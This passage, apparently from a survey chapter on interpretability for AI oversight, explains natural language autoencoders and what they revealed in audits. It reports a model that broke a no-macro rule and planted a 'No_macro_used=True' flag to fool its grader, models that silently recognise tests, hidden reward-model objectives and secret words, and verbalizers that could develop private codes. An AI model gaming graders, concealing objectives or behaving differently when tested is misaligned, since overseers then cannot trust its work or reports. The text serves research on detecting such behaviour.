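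It may be safer to have a separate assistant run the tests and explain the results. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat tool that works roughly like this. The user uploads a model and asks a question, the assistant passes the question to a suitable analysis tool, and the user gets an interactive chart with an explanation. The assistant can still misread a result, but the user can compare its explanation with the chart. Prasai and colleagues say the design makes analysis tools easier to use, but their abstract doesn't mention a test with users.

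Schut and colleagues similarly suggest letting chess players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. The players would learn from AlphaZero's play instead of from a description it gives of itself. For a language-model feature, people could write their own sentences and see how strongly each one activates the feature. Iterative explainers already do this, but here a person would learn from the results.

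### When there is no correct move

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's moves because they had good reason to think the moves were right. AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, and they could follow a continuation to see why a move worked. For the Diplomacy excerpts, the training records showed which came later. But suppose a feature labelled "withholding information" becomes active while a model summarises a contract. The overseer can't look up whether the model is withholding anything, so if they have misunderstood the feature, they may never discover the mistake.

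Researchers can measure when a feature is active, so they could teach people to predict it. They could copy the chess study by showing people a few texts that activate the feature and some near misses, then asking them to predict its activation on new texts. A control group could study texts for an unrelated feature before taking the same test. This would show whether people had learned the feature, but not whether the feature reveals deception. For example, perfectly predicting Gemma's "deception and betrayal" feature would not have exposed most of the model's lies in the Secret Agenda game.

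Researchers could test oversight itself by showing people transcripts from harmless models and from models with planted objectives, then asking which models they would investigate further. Only some of the people would also get explanations.

A study like this would also need many more answers than either of these two studies had. Researchers would need about 385 independent answers with explanations and the same number without to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% accuracy. The Diplomacy study probably had about eight answers with each hypothesis.

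## Natural language autoencoders, which put internal states into words

Most of the methods so far start with a feature and then describe it in words. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead describes a model's whole activation vector at one token in a few short paragraphs of English, without using a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented the method after Anthropic had used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The descriptions helped researchers trace a fault in Opus 4.6 to its training data, but many of the details in such descriptions are false.

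### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* (AV) turns an activation into text, and the *activation reconstructor* (AR) turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation vector $h$ at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They scale the vector to length 1.
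2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and $h$ takes the place of the numbers that would normally represent that token. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and produces an estimate of the original vector, $AR(z)$.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimate closer to $h$. It also rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to close estimates.

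Both models therefore work to reduce the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Like an SAE, an NLA learns by reconstructing activations, but it encodes them as text instead of as a list of feature activations.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

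$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If predicting the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

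Both models need preliminary training, because without it the verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This preliminary training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

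### Why the text needn't be readable or true

The loss compares two vectors without checking the text between them, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that people can't read. In some early runs without the preparatory training, the text did turn into gibberish while the FVE went up. Training on summaries from Opus helps keep the text in English, as does a penalty for moving too far from the style that the verbalizer learned from them.

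Descriptions in readable English could also contain a hidden code, for instance in the order of their points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before the reconstructor read them. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor mostly relies on what the words mean.

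But a readable description can still be wrong. When the researchers checked what the descriptions claimed about the input text, they found that a substantial share of the claims were false. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the FVE rose and the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers.

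Such errors are usually related to the text's subject. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes, which is sensible for claims about the input because anyone can check them against the text. Nobody has shown that this works for claims about the model's reasoning, where a verbalizer with a fixed bias could repeat the same mistake at every token.

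### What the descriptions showed about Claude

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. The descriptions clearly helped people oversee a model in this case, because the researchers could confirm the cause without the NLA. But they chose this case as one of several to present, so it doesn't show how often descriptions mislead them.

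A case from Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model had not written that it meant to mislead anyone. But anyone who read the script would suspect a trick too. Since the verbalizer is a capable language model, it may have inferred the same thing from an activation that represented only the script.

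Editing a description gives a more direct test. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference:

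$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. The model gave odd numbers more often with this steering than with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the steering didn't simply promote a word from the new description. However, the result is fragile because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

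### Test awareness that the model didn't state

Anthropic had already steered against SAE features to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests. With NLAs, its researchers tried to measure recognition directly. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, produced a description for each token, and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation.

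By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it was in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a blog post about the work, gives some of the rates:

| Setting | Responses counted as test-aware |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks with a chance to do something destructive | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
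| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

No one can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of this belief changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they steered the model toward test awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same.

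These checks show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. That could be a belief about being tested, but it could also be something else, such as the format of an exam question. On SWE-bench, some descriptions named the benchmark, but a model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without that changing its behaviour.

The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own, because a response counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If 1 description in 200 mentioned a test wrongly and the errors were independent, 22% of responses would count as aware. The low rate on claude.ai shows that errors are much rarer than that in ordinary conversation, but they could be more common on text that resembles an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one setting with another.

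A low rate isn't reassuring either, because the NLA measure can miss cases where the model suspects a test. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model said it suspected a test more often than the measure indicated. The 50 tokens often didn't include the sentence where it said so, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to that sentence didn't mention a test.

### Finding a hidden objective without the training data

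Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the Claude model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models. The 2025 audit used an SAE trained on the documents that described the objective, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on general text only. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model.

Without access to the training data, the agent found the underlying objective in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed the unnecessary chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. NLAs helped the agent see what the individual habits had in common, which was the hard part of the original audit, but didn't help it find many more of them. Even with an NLA, the agent failed in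 at least 85% of attempts, although the model did have an underlying objective to find.

The successes may also have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. It started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned about the invented study of reward models. It could have added that knowledge to its description when given an activation that represented only chocolate. An auditor might not mind, but the description would then be poor evidence of what the audited model represented at that moment. Starting the verbalizer from the original Haiku model would test this.

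A later experiment on other models makes the explanation less likely. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models trained to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The verbalizers came from the original models and had never learned the secrets. On identical text that contained none of the three words, the descriptions named a model's own secret at 12–25% of token positions and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%, so the verbalizers must have got the word from the activations.

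### Harder tests, and the effect of longer training

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests that resemble an auditor's work and have known answers. The tests use Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Test | What the description should reveal | How the researchers knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | A blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language | The collections of texts recorded it |
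| Hint influence | Whether a misleading mark caused a wrong answer in a quiz | They removed the mark and asked again |
| Fabrication | Whether the model had invented a fact or a status report | The information needed for the task was unavailable |

In the latent-knowledge test, Qwen usually guessed better from the NLA's descriptions of a text than from the text itself. The activations therefore contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. The benefit may be smaller for an overseer, because Claude Opus 4.8 guessed much better from the text alone than Qwen did from either source.

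Bazzani and Mossing then gave one version of the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and gave another version a weighted summary of earlier tokens as well. For the last 50 rounds of training, they had Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. The resulting NLA beat the basic one on most tests, and its claims about the input were substantially more accurate.

Rewarding accuracy from the start of training made the descriptions vague. For example, one passage about a Korean-language event mentioned Cornell gift cards. The basic NLA placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout made fewer errors because it was less specific, giving only "likely university setting".

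The accuracy reward also didn't cover claims that the judge couldn't check, including claims about the model's internal state, so it couldn't directly correct a false statement about why a model did something, the kind of error that would matter most to an overseer. A model that makes fewer errors about the input may also seem more reliable about its reasoning than it is.

Longer training had mixed effects. Every test score that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved a lot in the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, recovery of secret words kept improving for most of the training, while the scores for hint influence and blogger's age stayed flat. The score for a book's historical period fell, as did the score for whether descriptions mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The reconstruction reward improved throughout.

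The loss suggests why this can happen. Suppose a concept contributes a component of length $a$ to the activation vector, at right angles to everything else. Leaving it out of the description raises the squared error by $a^2$. In a made-up example, if the concept "this answer is invented" has a component of length 0.1 and the layout of a table has one of length 0.2, omitting the first adds 0.01 to the error and omitting the second adds 0.04. A verbalizer with room for only one of them should describe the table, even if the other concept decides what the model does next. Bazzani and Mossing give the same general explanation, that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps more with reconstruction.

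### Does an NLA explain anything?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the whole approach confuses identifying an activation with explaining it. A description used to rebuild an activation only has to identify it, much as a shirt can identify someone in a crowd, and doesn't have to give a true account of what the activation does. They imagine a description which notes that a state goes with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is softening bad news. If the words alone are enough to locate the state, the added claim could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

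The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate a version of their example. If both vectors have length 1, the squared error is $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Suppose the second description is the true one.

| Description | $\cos\theta$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic words | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Apologetic words; the model is softening bad news | 0.85 | 0.30 |
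| Apologetic words; the model is feigning regret to manipulate the user | 0.85 | 0.30 |

An overseer would react very differently to the last two, but training would reward them equally.

This shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Šekrst and Geld go further and conclude that the score does not depend at all on what a description claims about a state's role. That conclusion is too strong, and they concede elsewhere that such claims can change the reconstructed vector. If a model represents manipulation differently from tact, the false description should produce a worse reconstruction. Researchers have to test case by case whether models do so.

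The fabrication test is some evidence against them. Descriptions of invented facts sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", while genuine answers produced false alarms about 1% of the time. So a description can distinguish a made-up answer from a real one, which requires more than identifying the topic.

The evidence on causes is more favourable to their argument. The hint influence test most directly measures whether descriptions reveal why a model gave an answer, and it was one of two tests where neither longer training nor a better NLA improved the score. Even the existing score is hard to interpret. The judge saw 48 other descriptions labelled with the correct answers, so it could have relied on telltale wording even if no description stated the cause. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone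 for predicting how a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In tests so far, descriptions seem more reliable about what a model represents than about how that representation affects what the model does.

Šekrst and Geld also object to the standard advice, which is to treat a description as a hypothesis and confirm it by other means. Researchers could do that for the Russian answers, but there may be no other means of confirming a hidden objective in a real model. They propose reporting claims about a state's role separately and testing each by editing it. If the edit doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited vectors and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would take little extra work because the reconstructor already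 exists, but it would leave some questions open. As Šekrst and Geld say of the odd-number experiment, the steering may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt, whether or not the model had any belief about rewards.

### Asking questions about an activation

An overseer often has a particular question, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test, and an NLA's description may not address it. Pan and colleagues trained models to answer such questions using a method called LatentQA. They take activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction establishes some fact, for instance that the assistant will bring up paradoxes in quantum mechanics. The trained model receives the activations but not the instruction, and learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they perform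 better when their training includes reconstructing text from activations. AuditBench included activation oracles among its tools.

The drawback is that a question gives away part of the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can answer "yes" without using the activation. A description that mentions Russian when nobody has asked about it is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Some wrong answers were fluent and confident. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

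Oracles that started from an NLA were better than those that started from an ordinary copy of the model. But oracles that were first trained to predict the preceding text were often about as good, and took less compute to train.

### Using a verbalizer on SAE features

A verbalizer can also label features. Lin and Chanin gave one the direction of a single SAE feature, $f_j$, instead of a whole activation, and it produced a coherent description. This was unexpected because the verbalizer had probably never been trained on such a vector. This method needs no activating texts, so researchers don't have to choose which examples to show an explainer.

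*Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, a forum post, describes using a Gemma model's verbalizer to explain 45 features from a Qwen model, after a simple linear map had converted their directions into Gemma's activation space. The resulting descriptions were closer to those Qwen's own verbalizer gave for the same features than to those it gave for other features. One verbalizer might therefore serve several models. But the meaning sometimes changed. A feature for food and recipes was described as one for cooking mushrooms, and a reader who saw only that description would have had no reason to doubt it.

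The comparison measures whether two verbalizers agree, not whether either correctly describes when the feature is active. Comparing these descriptions with ordinary labels would require detection scores and tests on near misses. Other researchers have trained models to produce SAE labels, using features that are already labeled. Such a model may be fast, but it will tend to learn the faults of its training labels, such as vagueness and repetition.

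Verbalizers can also describe what fine-tuning changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted an original model's activation from its fine-tuned copy's activation on the same prompt, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most models trained to hide one. On models with emergent misalignment, this method did better than one that used only the models' answers, but worse than the best existing ways of comparing models.

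### Training an explainer or testing each feature

A trained explainer uses most of its compute during training, and each description after that takes little. The main phase of NLA training for Gemma 3 27B took 36 hours on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours. The public verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token transcript takes about 130,000 tokens. DAFI, an agent that tests and revises its explanations, uses almost six times as many tokens on a single feature.

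Long transcripts are still a problem, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in those longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues tested ways to choose which positions to describe, producing 4.7 million descriptions and checking which ones mentioned the threat under investigation. A simple ranking based on the structure of the chat, such as who was speaking, usually worked better than signals from the model's own computation. On three of four datasets, describing the top-ranked 5% of positions was nearly as likely to reveal the threat as describing them all. The ranking was trained on transcripts where the threat appeared in predictable places, so it might do worse on real transcripts.

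An iterative explainer describes when a feature is active in general, while a verbalizer estimates what is present at one token. The explainer's tests can also show that its first explanation was wrong, whereas a verbalizer's output is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. The two would work well together. An auditor could run a verbalizer over a suspicious answer, pick out a recurring theme, find the SAE features that match it, and reserve the more resource-intensive tests for those features.

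### What the words may leave out

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means the descriptions miss 20–40% of the variance in the activations. Some of that may be noise, but the loss gives no reason to think the missing part is unimportant for safety.

An NLA can also miss information by reading the wrong layer, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't know which layer to choose. The NLA that revealed the hidden objective used a layer just before the middle of the model. Another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Bazzani and Mossing likewise found that several secret words were easier to recover from earlier layers, which is why their version with 28 layers did better on those models.

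The model may not be able to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it, and the researchers are unsure whether an NLA would find it.

An alien concept would be even harder. The verbalizer could describe it roughly in familiar words, which would give the reader a plausible but misleading account. Or it could produce a new phrase that only the reconstructor could decode, which would improve the reconstruction. The penalty that keeps descriptions in ordinary English discourages the second option, so it also makes an NLA less likely to show that a concept has no ordinary name.
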